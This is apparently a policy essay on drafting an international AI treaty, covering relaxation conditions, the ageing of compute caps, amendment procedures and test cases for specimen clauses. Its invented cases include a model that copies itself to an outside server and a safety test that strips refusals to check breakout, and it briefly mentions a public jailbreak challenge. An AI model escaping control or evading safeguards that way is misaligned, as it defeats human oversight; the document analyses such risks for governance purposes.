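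This argument would probably fail, because people who discuss an AI treaty already foresee that outcome. The International Court of Justice interpreted the rule strictly in its 1997 ruling on Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to advances in environmental knowledge, and the Court held that these had not been completely unforeseen. A government that fears a rival outside the agreement should therefore ask for an express right to leave in that case. Without one, it may leave anyway and argue about the law later.

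### Conditions for loosening the limits

The parties would have less reason to withdraw if the agreement had a relaxation condition, so that they knew when its limits would loosen. Finke calls a condition that ends the whole agreement a termination condition. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse. They mostly cover early withdrawal by individual states.

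Finke assesses possible conditions by four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: whether the condition is met only when the risks are really under control, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- *Verifiability*: whether everyone can tell that it has been met.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: whether states keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
- *Precedent*: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

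The table gives Finke's ratings on the first three, next to how general or specific the wording of each condition would be.

| The limits loosen or end when | Wording | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Specific and precise | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | General and vague | Low | Low | High |
| All parties agree, with no condition in the text | Nothing to interpret | Medium | High | Low |
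| No AI-related incidents occur | Specific only if the text defines an incident | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project exists | Fairly specific | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have progressed far enough | General, and vague without an agreed test | High | Medium | Medium |
| A condition that the parties specify later is met | Open until then | Not rated | Not rated | High |

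It tends to be hard to find a condition for ending the limits that is both accurate and easy to verify. Everyone can tell when a date has arrived, but the date has no connection with whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the limits to end on 1 January could also spend the previous year stockpiling chips and preparing a huge training run. "Sufficient progress in safety" describes what the parties care about, but they would disagree about whether it had happened.

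Replacing the general phrase with a specific test only partly solves this. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test could have loosened its limits before anyone knew the defences would fail.

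The parties could ask a council of experts instead. If they ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 25 years, the answer will depend heavily on the experts' general outlook, and governments may not accept it. The council could judge solutions to a list of narrower problems, as mathematicians do for prize problems, but someone would have to be confident that solving the listed problems would make AI safe.

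The incident condition also looks less verifiable than its rating suggests. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them due to malicious actors. A condition that required no incidents would never be met, so the text would need to define how serious an incident must be to count. A government or company that wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. Under the global project condition, any state whose participation the text required could block relaxation by staying out.

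Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Verifiability may deserve a higher place, because Finke also assumes that states comply mainly to protect their reputations, and other governments can't blame a state for loosening its limits too early unless they can tell whether the condition has been met.

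### Finke's recommendation

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that limits training from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

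The design combines a specific date with a general instruction about what to work out before then. This seems reasonable when nobody yet knows what a good safety test would look like. Its weakness is that the agreement ends if the parties agree on nothing, not even an extension, so a government that wants to resume large training runs only has to reject every proposal until the five years are up.

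Drafters could reverse the default, so that the limits stay until the parties agree to loosen them. A government that wanted to train more would then have a reason to help find a good test, but a cautious government could withhold its agreement indefinitely, and some states might refuse to sign on those terms. As a compromise, the limits could continue automatically for the two extra years unless a large majority voted to let them lapse.

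Finke sets the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A party that saw an outside country begin building one could then leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, so most of them require longer notice. If every state capable of frontier AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

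That calculation is based on the needs of the state that leaves. The remaining states need time to negotiate, or to prepare for a competitor no longer bound by the agreement's limits. If the departing state had kept 10,000 H100s, it could pass the 10^24 FLOP cap about two days after its notice period ended. If the other parties had dismantled their large data centres, they might need much longer than four months to rebuild them. The notice period should therefore depend on how much hardware each party may keep, so negotiators should settle that first.

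## Dividing the text between treaty, annexes and later decisions

A fixed cap on training computation gets weaker even if no party leaves the agreement or votes to change it, because reaching the same capability takes less computation every year. An agreement that sets a cap therefore needs to give someone the power to change it. Drafters have to decide who that is, how quickly they can act and which parts of the text they cannot change.

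### How fast a compute limit ages

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and under 10^22 after about 4.2 years. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the model would start at the ban's threshold and end up small enough for a company to train on 16 chips in about a week without telling anybody.

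Threefold a year is probably too slow. It is close to a 2024 estimate of 2.83-fold, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance of a rate between twofold and 50-fold. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured the trend separately at many capability levels and found a weighted average of 60-fold and a median of 16-fold.

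| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What took 10^24 FLOP takes, after two years | Time until it takes under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^20 | 14 months |

None of these rates is well established. The error bars on the estimates that Epoch AI collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, largely because few developers publish how much computation they used. The estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training.

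A cap might itself slow the decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs much more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In one comparison, a transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny run, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If nobody could train above 10^24 FLOP, developers would gain less from changes like these.

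But better data would still help, and developers could train small models on the answers of existing large ones. Epoch AI cites an early model trained this way, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities while using 3 percent of the computation. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

### How long a change takes

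Scher and colleagues point out that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. When new questions about space came up, governments negotiated new treaties instead. The table shows some faster changes and how far the computation needed for a given capability would fall during the wait.

| Change | Time until it took effect | Fall at 3-fold a year | Fall at 10-fold a year |
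|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on listed ozone-depleting chemicals, 1990 | 8 months from adoption | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| A technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention that nobody opposes | About 9 months from the council's recommendation | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| The EU's ban on "nudification" apps | 12 months from the proposal of the law that contains it | 3-fold | 11-fold |
| New chemicals added to the ozone treaty, 1990 | 25 months from adoption | 10-fold | 130-fold |
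| The first limit on any ozone-depleting chemical | 51 months from the framework convention | 110-fold | 19,000-fold |

Most of these times leave out the earlier negotiations, so the real delays were longer. Even so, the gap between 8 and 25 months is large, and it was due to the procedure, since both changes came out of the same meeting.

### A framework convention and its protocols

In a framework convention, states first agree on aims and institutions, then negotiate limits in separate treaties called protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed its parties to research, exchange of information and "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required parties to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from July 1989 and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

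The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for changing its rules:

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The size and timing of cuts to chemicals already on the list | Anything else, such as adding a chemical |
| Vote, if there is no consensus | Two-thirds, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others | Two-thirds |
| Whom it binds | Every party, including those that voted against | Only the parties that ratify it |
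| When it takes effect | Normally six months after formal notice | Once enough parties have ratified it |

At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties used both. An adjustment turned the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and it bound every party by the following March. An amendment added other chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. It took effect in August 1992, but only for the countries that had ratified it. The United States did not ratify a later amendment, adopted in 2016 to cover a group of refrigerants, until 2022.

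In an AI agreement, lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be an adjustment, while a new limit on using finished models for research would be an amendment. Changes to the counting rules are harder to classify. Suppose the parties want a "training run" to include the computation that another model used to write the training data. The cap would stay the same, but some companies might have to halve the training they had planned. The agreement should specify which procedure applies to changes in the counting rules, because otherwise the parties will argue about the procedure before they discuss the change itself.

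Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider whether a framework convention would suit AI. They worry that states might otherwise create two rival treaties. The United States and its allies could agree on model safety in a way that protected their lead, while China and countries that felt excluded could agree on sharing the benefits and on stricter controls. A broad first text could bring both groups into one system, with conferences and a secretariat to keep negotiations going. States could leave the detailed rules to protocols written when they knew more, which would help with the usual problem that regulators know least about a technology when it is easiest to control.

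The main objection to adopting a framework convention first and adding protocols later is that it is too slow and imposes almost nothing at first. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN's framework convention on climate change, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The first protocol to the biodiversity convention took 10 years. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. Meanwhile, some governments treat the vague first text as the most they have to do.

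The ozone treaties were the exception, and they had unusual advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could foresee substitutes. Frontier AI also has only a few producers, but there is no safe substitute for superintelligence. Even the ozone treaties took over four years to impose their first limit, about as long as a compute requirement of 10^24 FLOP takes to fall below 10^22 if it falls threefold a year.

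Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, which would have a wide scope but also detailed obligations on whatever states already agree about. It would differ from most framework conventions in several ways:

- It would prohibit some kinds of AI from the start.
- An international institution would check compliance immediately, or at least run a basic system that the parties' conference could improve without a new protocol.
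- The text would list protocols that the parties had to negotiate, perhaps by set dates.
- Access to markets or to the benefits of AI would depend on compliance.

This answers much of the objection, provided that the immediate prohibitions are real. The deadlines look weaker, because states that promise to negotiate a protocol by a certain date may still fail to agree on one. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which Matz-Lück gives as an example of a hybrid, had detailed rules on shipping waste but left liability for later. Its parties adopted a liability protocol ten years later, which had still not entered into force 25 years after that. The first text should therefore include anything the agreement can't work without, such as the training cap and the inspectors' right of entry.

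### Technical annexes

A second way to layer the text is to put the technical detail in annexes and make those easier to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this. An amendment to its articles fails if a single party votes against it at the amendment conference. A technical change to an annex goes through these steps:

1. A party proposes it, and the organisation's Director-General evaluates it within 60 days.
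2. The Executive Council, on which 41 of the parties sit, decides whether to recommend it.
3. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If somebody objects, the question goes to the conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority.
5. The change normally takes effect 180 days after notice of its approval, for everyone.

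This is how the parties added novichoks to the schedules after the Salisbury attack. One government's objection delays a change but can't block it if most of the others want it.

Shipping now has a faster way to amend technical rules. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only if two-thirds of the parties actively accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect, mainly because too few governments completed the paperwork. Under the 1974 convention, a change to most technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. A country that objects isn't bound by the change, but most countries don't object.

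Scher and colleagues expect that a real AI agreement would put many of its numbers outside the main text, but they kept the numbers in the main text of their draft to make it feel more concrete. They leave other details to unwritten annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip, the list of chipmaking equipment and the method for certifying that a chip has been destroyed. These details suit an annex because they require technical more than political judgment and will need frequent correction.

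### A body with delegated power

An annex can still take most of a year to change. The third design lets a permanent body make the change itself. MIRI has published two versions of Article XIV, which covers revisions to its draft agreement, and they divide this power quite differently. The older version is on the If Anyone Builds It website.

| | Website version | Latest draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and methods, such as those for training limits | The technical secretariat, with a majority of the Executive Council | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the change |
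| Purposes of the articles, and voting or governance rules | An amendment that every party accepts | An amendment that the Executive Council adopts by consensus |
| Role of the other parties | A third of them must support considering an amendment, and any of them can block it | They can send the council recommendations, which it may ignore |

The website version also includes a procedure like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a change recommended by the council passes unless a party objects within 90 days. But the text does not send a contested change to a conference for a vote, so one objection seems to be enough to stop it. It is also unclear whether the procedure applies to technical changes or to amendments, which other paragraphs already cover.

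The latest draft adds an emergency power that lets the Director-General immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is the only procedure discussed so far that is clearly faster than AI development. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could announce the same change again on day 31. Negotiators should settle this, because the power would be almost permanent if repeats were allowed and very weak if they were not.

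Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. The rule lets any government block an increase in the cap, but it also lets any government block a reduction, and a fixed cap becomes looser every year. If progress is tenfold a year, a government that vetoed every reduction for two years would get the same effect as a hundredfold increase in the cap without having to propose one.

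The draft partly deals with this through a list of approved AI techniques, the only ones that training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use. A more efficient method is therefore forbidden in such runs until the technical body adds it to the list, and either the United States or China can veto the addition. Here a deadlock keeps the limits tight, but it can also block a harmless improvement. The list also doesn't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, where efficient methods may eventually matter most.

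The technical body would also need to know how quickly the cap was becoming outdated. Under Article XIII of the draft, it can test models that developers have trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. These results would be better evidence than anyone has now, because the body would know exactly how much computation went into each model. The parties could agree in advance to lower the cap tenfold if a model trained with 10^23 FLOP passes a test that previously required 10^24.

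### Limits now, the terms for loosening them later

Finke's plan limits training from the start and leaves the conditions for relaxing the limits until later, which reverses the order of the ozone treaties. Finke thinks the ozone order suited a problem that grew slowly and more or less steadily, whereas AI develops fast and exponentially. The first stage would also produce useful evidence about how safety research progresses while the limits are in force.

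This is the best answer to the complaint that a framework convention does nothing at first, although a government could still stall until the five-year term ended.

However, Finke plans only for increases in the cap. He acknowledges that better data and algorithms will keep improving models under a fixed cap, but includes no procedure for lowering it. Over five years, threefold annual progress would make the same cap 243 times looser in effect, and tenfold progress would make it 100,000 times looser. The parties could spend the whole first stage discussing when to relax limits that technical progress had already mostly loosened. The plan needs to include a power to lower the cap from the first day.

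Finke suggests that if the parties seem unlikely to agree unanimously on the conditions, the agreement could name a smaller group whose consent is enough. Smaller states might resist that, but it would stop one of them from holding up the second stage to win an unrelated concession.

### The EU's number and its list

The EU's AI Act already combines a compute figure that officials can change with a list of banned practices that only legislators can extend.

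The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend this threshold "when necessary" to keep up with changes such as better algorithms. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member governments) objects within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. The Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the duties by training more efficiently.

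So far the Commission seems to have been slow to use its power over the figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the number dated from 2023 and that tens of models were about to pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The official text still had 10^25 in late July. One difficulty may be that there are reasons both to raise the number and to lower it. Developers use more computation every year, which pushes unremarkable models over the line, but better algorithms let more capable models stay under it.

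Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans a list of practices, such as social scoring. The list did not originally include apps that make nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the list needed an amendment because these apps had spread since the Act was adopted. The Commission had no power to add the ban alone.

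The Commission proposed the omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. Members of the European Parliament added the ban in their amendments in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

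The first day of the ban comes just over a year after the proposal and about nine months after the amendments. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on how the bans apply are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

So a new ban passed in about a year through the seemingly slow procedure, while the seemingly fast one had produced no new number by the summer. A quick procedure helps only if someone wants to use it. The ban had wide support, and legislators could add it to a package that was already moving because companies wanted other parts of the Act postponed. A treaty would rarely have such favourable conditions. EU legislators can also bind all 27 member states without unanimous consent, whereas a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it.

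The new entry is worded more generally than "nudification apps". It covers systems intended to make such images, as well as other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A list needs updating less often if its entries describe results rather than products.

### Why states resist, and what has persuaded them

A government that signs a cap of 10^24 FLOP knows what it is giving up. If a body can lower the cap later, the government is also accepting limits it hasn't seen, one of which might stop its leading company's next model. Finke expects this to matter more for AI than in most areas, because governments are likely to change their minds quickly about the risks and benefits. If an agreement leaves them too little freedom to respond, they are more likely to break it.

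The United States also has a constitutional concern, because the Senate approves a treaty's text but not what an international body later adds. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because treating them as law would raise serious questions about giving legislative power to an international body. A later decision to lower an AI cap might face the same challenge unless Congress had already told an American agency to apply it.

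Under MIRI's latest draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for everyone, and no other party would have a vote unless it joined the council. A party that disliked an amendment could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters. It's hard to see why most countries, such as France or India, would sign without a seat on the council.

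Some existing treaties' solutions to this problem would suit AI better than others. Under the whaling convention, three-quarters of the members voting can change the rules, but a country that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts minke whales legally. Such exemptions reassure governments, and whale numbers can recover even if one country keeps hunting. But the country most likely to opt out of a lower training cap is one planning a large training run, and a single run could cause the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

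The shipping rule blocks a change for everyone if enough of the industry objects. An equivalent for AI would count chips instead of tonnage. The United States probably has enough of the world's AI chips to block any change by itself, and China would be unlikely to accept such a veto.

The ozone rule seems the most useful model. It binds parties that voted no, but only on chemicals they had already agreed to limit, and developing countries and the other parties cannot impose changes on each other. In practice the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helps, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to settle. An AI agreement could require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of those without. If the first group contained only the United States and China, though, a majority would require both of them, so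 each would again have a veto.

Drafters could avoid that problem by having the parties agree to a schedule before they sign, as the Montreal Protocol did with its first cuts. The cap could fall threefold every year unless both majorities voted to stop the reductions, and it could never go below 10^22 FLOP without a full amendment. A veto would then keep the reductions going instead of preventing them. If progress were tenfold a year, the schedule would be too slow, and after two years the cap would be about 11 times looser in effect than at the start. If the cap itself slowed progress, the schedule would be too strict, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters without much benefit. But each government could show its parliament the lowest cap it might face in every year of the agreement.

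## Testing three drafts on the same cases

Knowing the lowest cap its country might face doesn't tell a parliament whether the agreement would stop the right projects. Drafters can check this before signature by trying the text on invented cases. Disarmament experts already do something similar. In *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament*, Yanikömer describes an April 2025 exercise in which experts spent a day and a half on a hypothetical treaty. Three fictional nuclear-armed states disarmed under it, and a new regional organisation verified the process.

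A cheaper version needs a few lawyers and engineers and perhaps an afternoon:

1. Someone who did not write the draft picks the cases, including some harmless projects.
2. The group writes down what it wants to happen in each case before it reads the draft.
3. One lawyer argues that the draft forbids the project and another argues that it doesn't. If both arguments are plausible, the case counts as disputed.
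4. The group notes what evidence an accuser would need, who would decide and how long it would take to correct a bad result.
5. The group changes one assumption and goes through the cases again.

The second step is easy to skip, but people who read the draft first may talk themselves into wanting whatever it provides.

### Three specimen clauses

All three clauses are illustrations, and no state has proposed any of them. The broad ban is the two-sentence article from the beginning, with the words "or use" added:

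> No party shall develop or use an AI system that could escape human control, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Each party shall take whatever measures this requires.

The compute rule has a number and a list of exceptions, which are the three activities that Scher and colleagues name in their draft:

> No party shall carry out or permit new training that brings a model's total training computation above 10^24 FLOP, except for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

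The layered clause combines a general ban with a presumption and a body that can update it:

> 1. No party shall develop or use an AI system that could escape human control, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.
> 2. New training that brings a model's total above 10^24 FLOP counts as a breach of paragraph 1 unless the implementing body has authorised it. So does any use of the resulting model.
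> 3. The implementing body may change this figure, authorise a named project for up to a year, and decide whether any other case falls under paragraph 1. It shall decide within 60 days, and disputed work shall stop until it does.

### The cases and the results

The six cases are below, with what a cautious government would probably want in each.

- *The declared run.* A company announces that it will train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training should wait until somebody independent has examined the plan.
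- *The small dangerous model.* A company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and in a test it copies itself to an outside server without help. The company should stop running it.
- *The medical model.* A group of hospitals wants to train a model on scans and patient records with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It should go ahead.
- *The in-house model.* A developer finished training a model with 10^25 FLOP a month before the agreement took effect. It has not released the model, but thousands of copies now work on better training methods. This should stop, at least until someone has checked it.
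- *The safety test.* Evaluators give an existing large model further training so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then see whether it can break out of a sealed network. This should go ahead under tight security.
- *The military run.* A defence ministry trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP at a secret site. When satellite images expose the site, it says that national security is exempt. The training should stop.

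In the table, the words after each colon describe the evidence that would matter most. "Covered" means that the clause forbids the project.

| | Broad ban | Compute rule | Layered clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | Disputed: a forecast of what the model could do | Covered: the company's own announcement | Covered unless authorised: the company's own announcement |
| Small dangerous model | Disputed: test results that both governments accept | Not covered: the FLOP count | Disputed: test results that the body accepts |
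| Medical model | Not covered: a description of the model | Not covered: proof that it is medical | Covered unless authorised: the FLOP count |
| In-house model | Disputed: tests of the model and records of its work | Not covered: the date of its training | Disputed: tests of the model and records of its work |
| Safety test | Disputed: the security arrangements | Not covered: proof that it is a safety test | Covered unless authorised: the FLOP count |
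| Military run | Disputed: access to the model | Covered: chips and running time at the site | Covered unless authorised: chips and running time at the site |
| Who decides | Each government for itself | Each government for itself, using an agreed number | The implementing body |
| Time to correct a bad result | However long the governments take to agree on a reading | About two years, by amendment | 60 days, or about two years to amend paragraph 1 |

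The two-year figure is based on the 1990 amendment to the ozone treaty.

The declared run shows why the broad ban leaves so much in dispute. DeepSeek-V3 used the same amount of computation and is about two years old, so the company's government could argue that models of this size are plainly safe. An accusing government would answer that methods have improved. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the new run is equivalent to about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of two years ago, and if it falls tenfold a year, to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Both governments could hold their positions in good faith, and training would probably start while they argued.

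### Missed dangers and wrongly banned uses

The compute rule does best on a simple count. Its result is clear in all six cases, and in four of them it is the result a cautious government would want. The broad ban is clear in one case and leaves the other five to governments, which would mostly let their own companies continue. The layered clause stops the declared run and the military run, sends two dangerous models to the implementing body and delays two useful projects.

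However, the compute rule does well partly because its list happens to name two of the six cases. If the medical model were a weather model instead, the rule would ban it for two years or more. The two cases the rule gets wrong are also the two in which a dangerous model already exists. The rule would also make cases like the small model more common, because a company that can't train above 10^24 FLOP has a strong reason to look for dangerous capabilities below the limit.

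How much this matters depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a lost medical model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each missed danger counts as 1,000 units of harm and each lost useful project as 100. The compute rule misses two dangers, for a total of 2,000. Suppose also that the implementing body wrongly clears dangerous models a fifth of the time and never authorises anything useful, so two useful projects are lost. The layered clause then totals 0.2 × 2,000 + 200 = 600, which is much better even though the body performs fairly badly. But if a missed danger counts as only 100, the compute rule totals 200 and the layered clause 240. People who disagree about these drafts may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the models are.

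The layered clause has a practical weakness in the case of the small dangerous model. The body can rule on the model only if it learns about it, and it may have to rely on the developer, who ran the test, to report it. Scher and colleagues' draft handles this case better. A training run of this size falls in its middle band, so it needs inspectors' approval, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. Adding a similar middle band to the layered clause would be worth the extra length.

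The case of the in-house model shows another gap. The presumption applies only to new training, so it doesn't cover a model that finished training a month early, and the accuser can rely only on the vague words of paragraph 1. Extending the presumption to every existing model above the figure would cover too much. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly available, and most of their uses are ordinary. A narrower fix would be a second figure that limits how much computation a developer may use to have existing models do AI research. Inspectors would find it hard to tell research from other work, but they could at least ask a developer that declared no research why it was running thousands of copies.

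The wording of the broad ban seems to forbid making a system that could escape control, even for a safety test to find out whether it can. A good-faith reading in light of the agreement's purpose would probably allow the test, but a cautious legal department might not. That matters because the governments need such tests to settle the other disputes.

The compute rule allows the test by name, but someone still has to decide what counts as a safety evaluation, and that depends largely on what the evaluators intend. The United States and China tried a rule about intent in 2015, when they promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The layered clause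 avoids most of this problem by authorising a named project, so compliance depends on whether the evaluators kept to the agreed plan.

The defence ministry's claim fails under the text of the compute rule and the layered clause because neither has a national-security exception. The ministry would do better to call its project a safety evaluation, which the compute rule permits. Under any of the drafts, an accuser still has to get inspectors into the site or estimate the computation from outside. Some governments may refuse to sign without a national-security exception. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has one, and Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, takes this as a sign that a later effort at the United Nations may not produce a binding treaty.

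### Whether two years is too long to wait

A model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), helps to judge the correction times. In the model, a leading country and a rival six months behind both pause AI development. If the rival secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a rival that secretly restarted at month 24 would need only 5.74 months.

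The time left to respond therefore shrinks even if everyone complies, so the parties have to monitor each other more closely to deter cheating, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. If the countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months.

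These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and the model is about secret breaches. But a company that reaches a dangerous capability through a gap in the compute rule has advanced as far as one that cheated. An amendment that takes two years would arrive after the rival had caught up, even at the slowest speed in Gan's example. A government would probably withdraw rather than wait, especially if it could leave on the four months' notice that Finke recommends. The implementing body's 60 days would leave time to act in every month of the example, if someone noticed the problem promptly.

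### If nobody trusts the implementing body

So far the test has assumed a competent body that both governments obey, but no such body exists. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the AI dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no means of verification or enforcement. Older treaties often lack them too. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40 percent of the weapons they regulate.

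The broad ban and the compute rule give the same results without a trusted body, because they never relied on one. The layered clause does much worse. If the United States and China can each block the body's decisions, and each distrusts any decision that helps the other, the hospitals and the safety testers never get their authorisation. The disputes over the small model and the in-house model stay unresolved, as they would under the broad ban.

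Governments can also abuse the standstill rule. Disputed work has to stop until the body decides, so if it never decides, any government can halt any project abroad by complaining about it. Governments would soon ignore such complaints, including justified ones.

The presumption would still work for the declared run and the military run, because it depends only on whether a run exceeds the computation figure without authorisation. Drafters could make most of the rest workable by adding a fallback. If the body had not decided within 60 days, the standstill would end for work below the figure, and a short list of exceptions would apply above it, each with its own limit on computation. The clause would then work roughly like the compute rule, except that an accuser could still invoke its general ban against the small model.

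In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend instead that each government first oversee its own AI laboratories while states build an international institution for later. They found that international institutions had an outsized role in past inspections between adversaries, and they take this as evidence that an inspecting institution's credibility matters. National oversight could give governments early practice with cases like the in-house model, but it wouldn't reassure a rival, who would have to take the results on trust.

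Distrust might also raise the cost of monitoring, since each country would want to do all of it itself. In Gan's example, doubling that cost rules out cooperation from the first day, while halving it lets the agreement last 31.8 months. Even that is just over half the length of the five-year pause in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its publishers call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

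### If AI stopped changing quickly

If the body works but AI methods do not change, the compute rule improves most. A given capability would always need about the same computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the limit only if the drafters had set the limit too high at the start. One amendment could fix that. Scher and colleagues similarly write that a narrow definition would be easier to draft if AI were never going to change from its modern form.

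The broad ban would work better too, because each new model would behave much like earlier models of its size. Governments could settle the dispute over the declared run by looking at how DeepSeek-V3 had turned out. They might well conclude that the run was harmless. If so, the compute rule and the presumption would ban a useful model. The layered clause would still work, but its main advantage, speed, would matter less, so governments would have less reason to give a body so much power.

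Two of the results would hardly change. Inspectors would still have to get into the military site, and more chips would still make cheating faster, because the response time in Gan's model shrinks with growth in computing power as well as with research. If the number of chips also stopped growing, the response time would no longer shrink.

A drafter shouldn't count on any of this today. The in-house model alone makes the assumption rather fragile, since it is meant to find better methods.

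### What real exercises have found

The table is based on guesses about how governments would argue, not on evidence, and another group of lawyers might mark some of the cases differently. No published exercise appears to have given negotiators competing drafts of an AI agreement and compared the results, though several have tested related questions.

The closest comparison is a simulation that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, ran on 27 April 2026. *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes how five teams of university students played the five recognised nuclear powers and had to finish a fictional treaty on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. All five teams agreed in general terms that a human should stay involved. The fictional treaty's draft let each state choose from a "menu" of ways to show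 compliance, much as the broad ban leaves the measures to each party.

Some teams liked this flexibility, and others thought it left too much room for cheating. The American team had orders to get strict verification, because Congress would expect it, and also to protect American companies from foreign inspectors. Late in the talks someone proposed that every state use several methods from the menu but be free to choose which ones. The proposal drew interest but no consensus, and the teams ran out of time after two and a half hours. Most participants doubted that more time would have led to agreement.

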